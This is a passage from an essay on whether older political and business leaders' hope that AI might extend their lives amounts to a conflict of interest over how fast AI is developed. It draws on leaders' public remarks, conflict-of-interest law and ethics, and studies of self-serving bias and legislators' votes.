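Altman believes AI can greatly improve other people's lives, but he promises in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that OpenAI "will not put the world in harm's way" to achieve this. He thinks OpenAI should be ready to pause, slow down or hold back a model until it can make a convincing case that the model is safe. He also wants common standards among the companies and co-operation between the United States and China. These remarks do not show whether he is cautious, since an impatient man who was careful about his reputation would be expected to make them too.

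Son is the only one of these leaders to have brought up his own age and his hopes for AI together. In June 2024 he told SoftBank's shareholders, "I think I was born to realize ASI", meaning artificial superintelligence (Daniel, 2024, *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*). He also recalled weeping in 2022 because he was getting old, had limited time left and felt he had not yet achieved anything. He did not say that he hoped superintelligence would keep him alive.

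Son gives his reasons at greater length in a letter that SoftBank published a year later, when he was 67. He traces the ambition to a photograph of a computer chip that he saw at 17, which moved him to tears and which he kept under his pillow. He wants SoftBank to be the world's leading provider of superintelligence within ten years, and says the purpose of the enterprise is to bring happiness to everyone. He allows that an AI without empathy could pose significant risks, but does not believe AI is "that foolish". If the story of the photograph is accurate, his ambition predates old age by half a century, though age may still have made him less willing to wait.

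Musk has come closest to connecting the arrival of AI with his own lifespan. At the launch of his company's Grok 4 model in July 2025, he wondered whether AI would be good or bad for humanity and guessed that it would be good. Even if it was not, he added, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen" (Fortune, 2025). The remark expresses a wish to witness AI's effects, not a hope that AI will prolong his life. In 2022 he had told an interviewer that he was not afraid of dying and that people should not try to live for a very long time, because the old rarely change their minds and society would stagnate. None of these leaders has come closer to denying that motive, though he was 50 at the time and some people feel differently when they are older.

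Son's and Musk's remarks suggest that the usual form of the hypothesis is too narrow. An ageing person might want AI sooner to finish a life's work, or out of curiosity, without expecting to live longer. Doubts about rejuvenation would not weaken either motive. The curious person might also accept more danger than someone hoping for treatment, who gains nothing unless AI goes well. However, neither man has said that he would accept a greater risk to other people to see AI arrive, and Musk's comment may have been a joke.

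### The calls to slow down

In September 2026, several people inside the AI companies called for the race to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing forward at all costs seemed absurd to anyone who understood how serious the stakes were. He did not think any company had made its models safe enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer. Two days later, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he was leaving because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. He wrote in a post quoted by Axios that they were "gambling with our lives".

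Amodei's essay followed that weekend. According to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, leaders of some other large AI companies soon joined the call, and Altman said he too would slow the pace at OpenAI.

Coxon's complaint is partly about his own survival, but his concern for it is a reason for delay. The executives' statements are harder to interpret, because a chief executive could use the same words to call for a general slowdown out of fear of the technology, to hold back competitors, or to reassure the public. Still, the statements make it hard to claim that the people running these companies all want to move as fast as possible.

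### Lawmakers who don't use AI

Members of the US Congress are much older than the leaders of the AI companies. Roll Call's *Congress' wide age gap comes into focus* (2026) puts the average age at about 64 in the Senate and 58 in the House of Representatives. The Pew Research Center found similar medians, 64.7 and 57.5, for January 2025, when this Congress first met. The oldest member, Senator Chuck Grassley, is now 93, and the youngest, Representative Maxwell Frost, is 29. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reports that ten senators are 79 or older and that no other directly elected upper house in the world has a higher average age. Long-serving members are more likely to become committee chairs and party leaders, so the most powerful members tend to be even older.

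Lawmakers' age does seem to affect what they work on. James Curry, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, told Roll Call that older members of Congress spend more time on the concerns of older Americans, such as pensions, Medicare and elder care, regardless of the makeup of their districts. This makes it more plausible that lawmakers' age could also shape their view of AI. But Medicare is a familiar programme that pays for treatment now, while a senator who wanted faster AI to live longer would be betting on treatments that do not yet exist.

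Many older lawmakers don't appear to think about AI in that way at all. Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026), in *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, spoke to more than two dozen members of Congress and state governors who said that they had never used AI or had rarely done so. Several hold powerful posts:

- Roger Wicker, 75, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, answered "Heavens no" when asked whether he used it.
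- James Risch, 83, who chairs the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, does not use it personally.
- Rosa DeLauro, 83, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, does not either, and said she needed a "primer" on the subject.
- Maxine Waters, 88, could not remember whether she ever had.

One Republican senator, speaking anonymously, thought unfamiliarity with AI had helped produce a knee-jerk dislike of it among several colleagues. If so, age may make some lawmakers more hostile to AI rather than more eager for it. Frank Pallone, 74, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, doesn't think he has ever used AI and wants to "rein in this dangerous technology". He compared it to heroin, which nobody has to try before deciding to regulate it. Bernie Sanders, 85, called in December 2025 for a halt to building new AI data centres.

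The interviews are limited evidence about age because Otterbein and colleagues collected examples rather than a random sample, and some of the people who avoid AI are much younger. Andy Beshear, the 48-year-old governor of Kentucky, uses little beyond the summaries in search results. House Speaker Mike Johnson, 54, said in late 2025 that he didn't think he had ever used AI. Among older members, John Hickenlooper, 74, uses it "for everything", Bobby Scott, 79, uses it every day, and Don Beyer, 76, went back to university for a master's degree in machine learning.

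Using a chatbot is different from expecting AI to extend life. A daily user might value it only for drafting letters, and someone who never uses it might still have read that AI may cure ageing. Still, a lawmaker who needs a primer on AI is unlikely to be counting on it for a longer life. That motive is more plausible in someone like Beyer, who knows the subject well and is old enough to care how soon such advances arrive. But in 2023 he co-sponsored a bill to make AI developers disclose more about how they train their models, which someone trying to speed up AI development would be unlikely to support.

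### The missing evidence

The most direct claim that fear of ageing drives the AI race comes from a forum author, who notes that even optimistic researchers put the risk of extinction above zero. The author thinks they run that risk partly for money, but more fundamentally because ageing will kill them anyway, so they feel they have nothing to lose and see AI as the ultimate means of life extension. A reader replied that there was no evidence for this, and that humanity showed little sign of prioritising research on ageing. The author agreed that the argument was speculation, but added that evidence would be very hard to get because wanting to live forever is taboo and most people who want it will not admit it.

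The taboo is probably real, but it is not a substitute for evidence. If both enthusiasm for longevity and silence about it support the theory, nothing a leader says could count against it. "Nothing to lose" is also a poor description of Altman or Zuckerberg, who can expect to live about another forty years without help from AI. It would fit Ellison or Trump better.

Private messages are more likely than public speeches to reveal a motive tied to age, and Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made some of these messages public. In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that, if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. Other emails from OpenAI's early years concern money, control of the company, and the fear that Hassabis might use AI to become a dictator. These are strong personal motives for speed, and none of them depends on age. But Altman was 30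 in 2015 and Musk was 43, so their emails are weak evidence of how a man of 80 thinks. No comparable set of private papers is public for Ellison, Son, Trump or Xi.

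## Whether an age-driven stake counts as a conflict of interest

No public record shows an older leader hurrying AI development to live longer. But under the definition now standard in medicine, a person can have a conflict of interest without ever acting on it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson developed that definition in 1993, and the US Institute of Medicine adopted a version of it in 2009. The National Academies' chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* sets out that version, under which a conflict exists when circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgement about a primary interest.

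The primary interest is the aim that an office exists to serve, such as a patient's health. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends or family. Most secondary interests are legitimate, as wanting to stay alive clearly is, and they become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision.

The Institute had two reasons for looking at the situation rather than the person's motives. Outsiders can rarely work out why someone made a decision, and seriously trying to find out would mean prying into their private life. Both reasons apply to age. Nobody can tell from outside whether Trump's resistance to a pause has anything to do with his being 80, and few people would want a committee to question presidents about their fear of death.

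The Institute wanted claims of conflict to rest on common experience and on research into what sways people, not just on temptations that critics can imagine. It also distrusted rules against merely "perceived" conflicts, because they let badly informed critics accuse people who have done nothing wrong. A critic of an older leader therefore doesn't need evidence about that leader's mind, but does need some reason to think that this kind of stake tends to sway people.

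The philosopher Michael Davis puts more emphasis on the relationship between two people. *Conflict of Interest*, a study of the idea across law and government, quotes his definition, in which an interest tends to interfere with the proper exercise of a person's judgement "in another's behalf". Under this definition, a person can have a conflict of interest only if they have a duty to judge for someone else.

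*Michael Davis' Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"* considers an engineering professor whom a university asks to help award research grants from a fund to which the professor also wants to apply. The professor may judge rival proposals too harshly, or may try so hard to be fair that he judges them too generously. Even he cannot know which will happen. Davis objects to conflicts of interest because they make judgement less reliable, whichever way the error goes. An 80-year-old president who knew that people suspected him of a selfish motive might likewise delay AI for longer than was sensible, to prove them wrong. If AI does bring the cures that Bostrom expects, that mistake would also lead to deaths.

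*Conflicts of Interest and Self-Dealing in the Professions* (2004) defends a definition that depends more on what the person wants and believes. Someone has a conflict only if a competing interest makes it difficult for them to do their duty, though the interest can be one they wrongly believe they have. A man who cared nothing for his daughter would have no conflict in a decision that affected her. On this view, Musk had no conflict over ageing in 2022 if he meant what he said about not fearing death. A senator who has never heard that AI might cure ageing has no conflict either. But a leader who wrongly believed that AI would make him young again would have a conflict.

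### Duties to different people

A chief executive's main legal duty is to the company and its shareholders. If the shareholders want fast growth, an older chief executive's personal reasons for wanting speed are consistent with that duty. Shareholders would have little reason to complain unless the haste hurt the business.

An age-driven stake becomes a conflict of interest once a decision-maker's duty includes other people's safety. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects. A director's personal wish for faster AI development could interfere with that balancing. The duty is legally weak because Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, lets only sizeable shareholders sue to enforce it.

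An investor who spends his own money has no duty to exercise judgement on anyone else's behalf. If Ellison bet his private fortune on AI because he was 82 and wanted a cure for ageing, he might wrong the people he endangered, but on Davis's account he would have no conflict of interest. SoftBank, however, is a listed company, and Son invests on behalf of its shareholders. A man of 69 who longs to see superintelligence might pay too much for it, and the shareholders would bear part of the loss. That would be a conflict of interest even if AI posed no danger to anyone.

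Legislators owe duties to so many people that their primary interest is hard to identify. Some of their constituents are old or ill and would gain from speed, while others are young and would gain from caution. The Institute of Medicine calls a clash between two duties a conflict of obligation. Its example is a doctor who must keep a patient's contagious disease confidential but also wants to stop the patient from harming someone else. A legislator who weighs old constituents against young ones has a similar conflict. An 80-year-old legislator also has a conflict of interest, because their own prospects might influence the decision. Heads of government are in much the same position.

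Davis allows someone with a conflict to carry on if the employer or client understands the problem and agrees, and carrying on would not bring the profession into disrepute. A president could argue that voters knew his age and accepted it when they elected him, but few of them can have had life extension in mind. Davis also expects the person with the conflict to explain what might go wrong, and thinks the professor in his example has not explained enough.

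### An interest other than money

Most rules on conflicts of interest concern money. The Institute of Medicine thought money was easier to measure than other interests, and so easier to regulate fairly, but not more corrupting. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, want to keep the term narrow for a different reason. They fear that if every belief, loyalty and life experience counts as a conflict, conflicts will seem too common to manage, and companies that pay scientists will escape attention.

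They accept that some conflicts are not financial, as when a married couple work in the same laboratory. To separate conflicts from ordinary interests, they ask whether the person could in principle get rid of the interest, whether it consistently pushes judgement in one direction, and whether its influence can spread beyond one person and one occasion.

An age-driven stake fails the test of removal, because a researcher can sell shares in a company but can't change their age. Bero and Grundy add that if standing aside is the only remedy, the interest is part of the person's role or identity and not a conflict. They list age, along with race, gender and religion, among the personal identities that researchers should reflect on.

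The direction of the bias is less clear. A self-interested 80-year-old usually gains from faster AI development, but not one who believes that the catastrophe risk is high and that a few years' work would nearly eliminate it. Drug company funding biases research more predictably, towards results that favour the company. But Bero and Grundy require only that the bias be consistent "within a set of circumstances", and a leader's beliefs about the risk might be one of those circumstances.

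Tobacco companies paid enough scientists to distort the published research on second-hand smoke. One person's age cannot bias a whole field that way, but a president's decision about AI might affect everyone alive. Bero and Grundy note that conflicts arising from personal relationships can do more damage when the person who has them is in a position of power.

Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2017), in *The dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine*, reject the distinction between financial and non-financial interests. They argue that a need for different remedies would not mean that only one kind can create a conflict. They cite the Tuskegee study, in which researchers sacrificed the health of African-American men with syphilis to satisfy their curiosity about the untreated disease, and the religious views that held back stem cell research in several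 countries. They also doubt that financial interests are as easy to assess as they seem, because even small gifts can change people's decisions.

Wiersma and colleagues give an example that comes close to the case of an ageing leader, in which a committee is deciding whether to subsidise a new medicine and one member has an illness it might treat. They would expect the member to declare this. The committee could then discuss it, limit the member's vote or ask them to stand aside.

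Neither the sick member nor the leader can remove their stake by selling it. If the member has a conflict of interest, an 80-year-old who decides how soon a treatment for ageing might arrive seems to have one too. The cases differ in degree, however. The committee's medicine already exists, whereas the leader's treatment depends on advanced AI arriving safely and then on years of medical research. The committee can also probably find members without the illness.

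Michael Bayles, who wrote on professional ethics, gives another reason to doubt Bero and Grundy's test of removal. Doctors want both income and leisure, so those paid for each treatment have a reason to do too much, and those on a salary too little. *Conflicts of Interest and Self-Dealing in the Professions* quotes his conclusion that this conflict "cannot be removed". If he is right, the test would exclude a financial conflict that is among the most familiar in medicine.

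*Beyond Money*, discussing doctors who refuse to provide treatments on grounds of conscience, observes that non-financial interests are often hard to connect with self-interest. This difficulty does not arise for an age-driven stake, because someone who hurries AI in order to live longer is seeking a benefit for themselves, much as a shareholder does. A doctor who follows a religious belief may be worse off for it.

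Bero and Grundy's practical worry remains a good one. They cite an analysis of the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that every case where experts stood aside because of "intellectual" conflicts ended in a decision that favoured industry. Excluding older people from decisions about AI might similarly leave those decisions to younger people with more shares.

The dispute is still open. Schwab (2019), in *Defining Conflicts of Interest in Terms of Judgment*, proposes defining conflicts of interest in the broadest terms, as threats to good judgement. That definition would clearly include an age-driven stake and many of the interests that Bero and Grundy want to exclude. Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research*, found general agreement that such conflicts matter but no agreement on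 how to deal with them.

### An interest that millions share

Section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, makes it a crime for officers and employees of the executive branch to take part "personally and substantially" in certain matters that affect their own finances. It does not apply to the president, the vice president, members of Congress or federal judges, so it covers Bessent's work on AI but not Trump's.

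Even for the officials it covers, section 208 would not apply to an age-driven stake. It applies only to financial interests in a "particular matter", which the Office of Government Ethics' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) defines as one that focuses on specific people or on "a discrete and identifiable class". The definition excludes broad policies for a large and diverse group, and the office left it unchanged in its 2021 edition.

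The regulations give examples of what counts as a particular matter. An official may work on a bill for broad health care reform, regardless of their own medical bills, because it is meant to affect everyone in the country. A section of the same bill that limits prescription drug prices is a particular matter because it focuses on pharmaceutical companies. Deciding whether to seize a certain oil field is also a particular matter, but deciding how the United States should respond to the invasion of an ally is too broad to be one. By the same reasoning, the statute would probably not cover a national policy on the pace of AI. It would cover a decision about whether one company may train one model, so an official who held shares in that company would have to recuse themselves.

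The effect on the official's finances must also be direct and predictable. An effect that depends on speculative events does not qualify, and living longer because AI develops faster depends on several such events.

Officials have nevertheless faced ethics questions over interests that they share with much of the population. In 2022 two Republican members of Congress, Virginia Foxx and James Comer, called for an investigation into whether staff working on President Biden's plan to forgive student loans, or their families, would benefit from it, according to Fortune's *GOP reps accuse Biden staffers of profiting off student loan debt forgiveness* (2022). An email from the Office of Government Ethics shows that a few weeks earlier Emory Rounds, the government's chief ethics official, had asked whether he could join discussions about how section 208 applied to people with student loans.

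The Ash Center's *Avoiding conflict over conflicts of interest* describes an education economist who could not work on federal student loan policy because, like tens of millions of other Americans, she had a student loan. Archon Fung and Dennis Thompson, whose definition of conflict of interest the Institute of Medicine adopted, consider this a mistake. They argue that overzealous rules discredit sensible ones and that cumbersome rules may deter capable people from public service. The economist's possible gain was also far more certain than anything an older official could expect from faster AI.

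The U.S. *Rules of the House of Representatives* cover personal as well as financial interests, requiring members to vote unless they have a "direct personal or pecuniary interest" in the outcome. Under the House's precedents, an interest counts only if the question affects the member directly and "not as one of a class". An 80-year-old member could therefore vote on an AI bill even if it mattered far more to the old than to the young.

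The House Ethics Committee defends this approach by arguing that voters may have chosen a member to serve interests they share, and that a member who had to abstain on those issues could not represent them. This defence works well for an 80-year-old whose district is full of retired people, but it is weaker if most of the voters are young, because the member's age then gives them different interests from the people they represent.

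British rules differ on whether an interest that many people share can count as a conflict. In 1811 the Speaker of the House of Commons, Charles Abbot, ruled that an interest barred a member from voting only if it was financial and belonged to that member separately, not in common with the king's other subjects. Under the stricter model code that the Local Government Association published in 2020, English councillors should normally keep out of a decision if it affects their finances or well-being more than it affects most residents of the area and a reasonable person who knew the facts would expect this to influence them.

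That test covers well-being as well as money, and it compares the councillor's interest with other people's. An 80-year-old can have many times as much at stake as a 42-year-old, which might well be enough to meet it. But councillors do not set the pace of AI. British ministers have more influence over it, and their rule is vaguer. The Ministerial Code, as quoted by Transparency International UK, requires them to avoid actual or perceived conflicts with their "private interests".

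Conflict-of-interest rules that exempt shared interests work best when the whole public has the same interest, because an official who serves himself then serves everyone else too. They protect the public much less when the official belongs to a large group on one side of a dispute, as an 80-year-old does in the dispute over how fast to develop AI.

### Nobody is without an age

Young people also have a personal stake in the pace of AI, although theirs usually favours delay. A rule that disqualified everyone with such a stake would leave nobody to decide.

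The US Supreme Court faced a similar difficulty in *United States v. Will* (1980). A group of federal judges had sued the government after Congress blocked or reduced their pay rises in four successive years. Every federal judge, including the justices, stood to gain if the suit succeeded, and a federal statute required judges to withdraw from cases in which they had a financial interest. The justices decided the case anyway under the rule of necessity, which English judges had recognised by 1430. The rule allows a judge with a stake to hear a case when no judge without one is available. The judges who sued won the rises for two of the four years.

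Under the rule of necessity, such a judge has a conflict, but it is not a sufficient reason to withdraw. Bero and Grundy would say instead that an interest nobody can get rid of is not a conflict.

Age also differs from judicial pay because some people have almost nothing to gain or lose. Suppose the treatment is ten years away and another year of safety work would cut the catastrophe risk from 10% to 9%. At American death rates, a self-interested person in their early fifties would hardly care whether developers took the extra year. If the year would cut the risk to 7%, the indifferent person would be in their late sixties. Picking a neutral decision-maker by age therefore requires knowing how much a year's delay would reduce the risk, which is a large part of what the decision-maker has to decide.

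In a 2012 article, the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule questioned treating the maxim that nobody should judge their own cause as a general ban. He pointed out that American public law often departs from the maxim. Members of Congress set their own salaries, for instance, although a change takes effect only after the next election, and each chamber settles disputes over its own members' elections. Vermeule sees impartiality as one value among several, and thinks a strict ban can sacrifice too much expertise or institutional independence. A ban on leaders over 70 would remove the presidents of the United States and China from decisions about AI, and their replacements would have stakes of their own. Vermeule's argument is weaker where an impartial person could take over with little loss.

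### Years of life compared with shares

Shares and options in AI companies are a much clearer conflict of interest. An executive-branch official who holds shares in an AI company breaks section 208 by working on a matter that directly and predictably affects those shares, unless an exemption or waiver applies. The Office of Government Ethics says the dollar amount doesn't matter. Congress is more lenient with its own members. According to the House Ethics Committee, they must disclose their assets but generally don't have to sell them or abstain from votes that affect them. If a member proposes a tax benefit for a particular company, however, even a few directly held shares in it would probably count as a financial interest, though the committee says shares held through a diversified fund generally would not.

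Company law is even more relaxed, because shares are supposed to make a chief executive work for the other shareholders. Under Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations, owning stock does not by itself give directors a conflict of interest when they balance profit against the public's interests. But an executive's shares are a reason for the public to worry, because they reward the executive for taking risks that other people bear.

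For a founder in his early forties, the financial stake is almost certainly stronger than the age-driven one. An Anthropic founder would keep about $3.4 billion in shares after giving away the pledged 80%. If a year's delay cut the value of those shares by 1%, he would lose $34 million. Bringing a treatment forward from eleven years to ten would raise a 42-year-old's chance of reaching it by at most 0.4 percentage points. He would have to value his own survival at $8.5 billion for the two stakes to matter equally. American regulators commonly value a life at around $13 million when judging safety rules, which would make the 0.4-point gain worth about $52,000.

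Rich people would pay far more than that to stay alive, and the comparison could be reversed for a very old billionaire. The same one-year acceleration would raise Ellison's chance by about six percentage points. Another billion dollars would change little in his life, and he cannot yet buy thirty more years at any price.

The table compares the two kinds of stake under the main definitions and rules.

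| Definition or rule | Age-driven stake | Shares in an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| National Academies | A conflict, if such stakes tend to sway people | A conflict |
| Davis | A conflict for anyone with a duty to judge for others | A conflict for anyone with such a duty |
| *Conflicts of Interest and Self-Dealing in the Professions* | A conflict only if it makes the duty harder to carry out | A conflict only if it makes the duty harder to carry out |
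| Bero and Grundy | Not a conflict, because nobody can get rid of it | A conflict |
| Section 208 | Not covered | Covered in decisions focused on AI companies |
| House voting rule | No bar to voting | Usually no bar to voting |
| English councillors' model code | Possibly covered | Covered |

A reader could agree with Bero and Grundy and still worry about an 80-year-old president's stake, or prefer the Institute of Medicine's definition and think the stake too small to matter. The Institute graded the severity of conflicts by how likely the interest is to sway the decision and how much harm could follow. The interest is more likely to sway the decision the more valuable it is and the more freedom the person has to decide. The potential harm grows with the number of people affected and is greater the less accountable the person is.

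Whether the person could avoid the conflict also matters. Hill and Painter observe in *Compromised Fiduciaries* that the law copes best with direct self-interest, such as when an official negotiates for a job with a company while dealing with it for the government, because the law can simply prohibit the act. An age-driven stake is just as self-interested but involves no act to prohibit. A chief executive can go without shares, as Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he did at OpenAI, and it is fair to ask one who keeps them why. It is unreasonable to blame a leader for being 80, but other people can still decide how much to leave to that leader's discretion.

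The size of the stake depends heavily on the decision. A delay of a few weeks hardly matters even to an 80-year-old. But if a ten-year halt moved the treatment from ten years away to twenty, an 80-year-old's chance of living to see it would fall from 44% to under 4%, while a 42-year-old's would fall by only six or seven percentage points.

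## Whether personal stakes and age change what leaders do

By the Institute of Medicine's definition, an older leader who hopes AI will lengthen their life has a conflict of interest only if stakes of this kind tend to sway people. No study has tested this directly by comparing the decisions of older and younger leaders who have that hope. Researchers have instead studied people who took sides in a dispute, legislators voting on matters that affected their children or savings, and companies and towns run by people of different ages. Personal stakes often influenced judgement in these studies. But people become more cautious as they age, which could offset an older leader's reasons for haste.

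### Believing one's own side

In 1993 George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and two colleagues gave pairs of students 27 pages of testimony from a real accident case. One student played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and they had half an hour to agree on a settlement. Before negotiating, each privately guessed how much a judge had awarded. According to McAdams (1998), a review of experiments in law and economics, the plaintiffs' guesses were on average $14,527 higher than the defendants'. That gap was almost half the judge's actual award of $30,560, even though both sides knew they had read the same testimony.

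Two years later the same researchers varied when students learned their roles. When students found out after reading the file, 94% of pairs settled, and the two sides made similar predictions. When they found out beforehand, only 72% settled, and their predictions diverged. People therefore seem to become biased while taking in the evidence. A leader who already hopes for a longer life when he first reads about the dangers of AI may judge them differently from one who learns of the dangers first.

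The size of this effect is uncertain. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles in advance again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication a success, because the results were mostly in the same direction as the original ones and the students' self-serving weighing of legal arguments accounted for the drop in settlements.

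Personal stakes also bias professionals. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, describe a similar bias in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five invented cases in which the accounting rules were unclear. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%. The auditors' age made no difference, but their average age was 29 and the oldest was 55.

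A second experiment by Moore and colleagues showed that people who know they may be biased can still badly underestimate how much. Volunteers advised either the buyer or the seller of a fictional company, then privately estimated its value. They earned a bonus if they came close to the estimate of a panel of professors, which was $14 million. Sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by only about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

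Advisers on a fixed fee were biased too, and giving advisers a share of the gains did not detectably change their private estimates. With only 56 advisers across three pay schemes, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. If the result is right, taking a side distorts judgement more than a financial stake does. Everyone who runs an AI company has taken a side, so this bias could affect Altman at 41 as much as an executive twice his age. The experiments are therefore better evidence that working for an AI company affects judgement than that old age does.

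Asking leaders about their motives may reveal little. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their noticing. An 80-year-old who sincerely denies that his age affects his view of AI could be mistaken, as could a critic who is sure that it does.

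Warning people about the bias does not seem to help. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes earlier research in which negotiators who had learned about it expected to see it in their opponents but thought themselves immune. The three researchers then had 98 business students bargain for results that counted towards their course grades, and asked half of them to list the weaknesses in their own case first. Only 4% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others, and the gap between the two sides' predictions shrank from about $21,800 to $4,700. An older leader might likewise judge more fairly after writing out the best arguments for delay, though students in a half-hour exercise have much less invested in their position than a president does.

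### When a vote affects the legislator's own family

The stake that American legislators once had in conscription is a closer parallel to an ageing leader's stake in AI. *No Kin In The Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2017) examines votes in Congress on the draft from 1917 to 1974. The government drafted only men, so a senator with a 20-year-old son had a reason to fear the draft that a senator with a 20-year-old daughter did not, and the child's sex was a matter of chance. The main sample covers 140 votes, 2,287 legislators and 5,421 of their children.

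Legislators with draft-age sons were 10–17% less likely to vote for conscription than those with only daughters of the same age. In Tufts Now's *How Personal Interest Sways Politicians' Votes* (2024), McGuirk puts the difference at 7 to 11 percentage points, compared with average support of about 58%. This difference was about half the effect of having a president from the opposing party.

A legislator with a son of draft age might have opposed conscription because he had learned more about it rather than to protect his son. To separate the two explanations, McGuirk and colleagues looked at fathers whose sons passed the upper age limit. These fathers still had the same knowledge, but their sons could no longer be drafted. Their support for conscription rose by 10.7 points on average. The researchers think information also played some part, since their estimate is larger when they compare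 different legislators than when they follow the same one over time. Fathers of draft-age sons were no less hawkish than other legislators on measures unrelated to the draft.

This stake resembles an older leader's. It was a matter of life and death, it depended on somebody's age, and nobody could sell it. The two stakes are also similar in size. About 16 million Americans served in the Second World War, and some 400,000 of them (roughly 2.5%) died. An 80-year-old's stake in getting a treatment in ten years instead of eleven is perhaps three to six percentage points, depending on how likely rejuvenation is.

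But a legislator knew what war did to young men, and the army could call up his son within months, whereas rejuvenation is still hypothetical. The difference probably matters a great deal, because the fathers do not seem to have been calculating. One vote in a chamber of 435 seldom decides anything, so voting against the draft did little to keep a son at home. The fathers were presumably reacting to a danger they could vividly imagine. Most older politicians have no comparably vivid hope of living to 150. A president who had that hope would also have more reason to act on it, since his decision could change when rejuvenation arrives.

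McGuirk and colleagues were mainly interested in legislators who had no son at risk. They theorize that leaders choose war too often when other people suffer the consequences. They estimate that if every member had had a draft-eligible son, 30 of the 88 votes that went in favour of conscription would have gone the other way, and the Senate would have voted to end the draft in 1970. By the same reasoning, a leader with few years left might be too ready to accept a risk of catastrophe when the young have far more to lose. But many older leaders have children and grandchildren, and the study is good evidence that concern for one's children affects votes.

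Another natural experiment with legislators' children has held up less well. Washington's *Female Socialization* (2008) found that each additional daughter made members of Congress more likely to vote liberally, especially on reproductive rights. *Revisiting a Natural Experiment* (2023), by Green, Hyman-Metzger and colleagues, extended the analysis to eight earlier and eight later congresses. It reproduced Washington's result for 1997 to 2005 but found no effect before or after, according to *Having daughters might not move politicians' votes on women's issues* (2023). The members Washington studied kept voting in the same pattern in other years, but their colleagues did not. Green's team call the effect a statistical aberration in the *Replication Materials For "Revisiting a Natural Experiment"*.

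The failure calls for some caution about the conscription study, which also relies on the sex of legislators' children. But that study covers four wars, and it could compare the same man's votes before and after his son was no longer at risk of being drafted. Washington could not run a similar check, because a legislator with a daughter does not later stop having one. The conscription study also concerns danger to someone the legislator loved, whereas Washington's concerns how having a daughter may change a politician's sympathies.

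Politicians' personal wealth also seems to affect how they vote. Tahoun and van Lent (2019), in *The Personal Wealth Interests of Politicians and Government Intervention in the Economy*, studied the 2008 vote in Congress on rescuing the banks. About 30% of House members owned bank shares. Politicians whose wealth was exposed to the crisis were almost 60% more likely to vote for the rescue than those whose wealth was fairly safe.

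Politicians choose their shares, so those who own bank stock may simply think more highly of banks. Tahoun and van Lent therefore also looked at the returns that politicians' spouses earned on their pension plans during 2008, which are less likely to reflect the politician's own beliefs. These returns were strongly correlated with the vote as well. This evidence is useful but weaker than the conscription study's, because the sex of a child is closer to random than the returns on a spouse's pension.

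The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Conflicts of Interest?*, an account of the same research, adds that a politician's holdings explained less of the vote where constituents were likely to be watching closely. Voters can look up a politician's shares and see who profits from a vote. They also know their president's age, but few would think of it when he rejects a pause in AI development, so their scrutiny probably does little to limit the influence of an age-driven stake.

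Burden's *Personal roots of representation*, which covers tobacco regulation, school choice, and religion and bioethics, argues that legislators' own values, experiences and interests can influence policy as much as the usual political pressures do. Burden finds that these personal factors count for more when legislators take the initiative than when they react, and more when they defend the status quo than when they challenge it. Rapid development is currently the status quo in AI, so a committee chair who lets a bill for a pause die would be making the kind of decision in which personal factors count for more. But these factors include values and experiences as well as interests, and a legislator who votes according to his religion is not seeking a benefit for himself.

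Legislators have some freedom to follow their own views. *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (Matsusaka, 2025) compared 4,192 votes by state legislators with the results of referendums on the same 33 laws. The legislators voted with the majority in their district 66% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Competitive elections, term limits and media attention made no reliable difference. Ideology explained most of the votes, and constituents' opinions came second.

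Ideology may also explain leaders' positions on AI better than age does, since Trump and Vance are 38 years apart and have both favoured speed. But if an age-driven stake moved votes by ten points, as having a draft-age son did, it could decide a close vote even if it couldn't be seen in any one leader's behaviour.

### Older people take fewer risks

Older people are on average less willing to take risks, which seems to count against the hypothesis. *Risk Attitudes Across the Life Course* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2015) uses data from two large surveys in which many of the same people took part repeatedly. The Dutch survey ran from 1993 to 2011 and covered financial risks, such as borrowing money to invest. In the German survey, people were asked six times between 2004 and 2011 to rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10.

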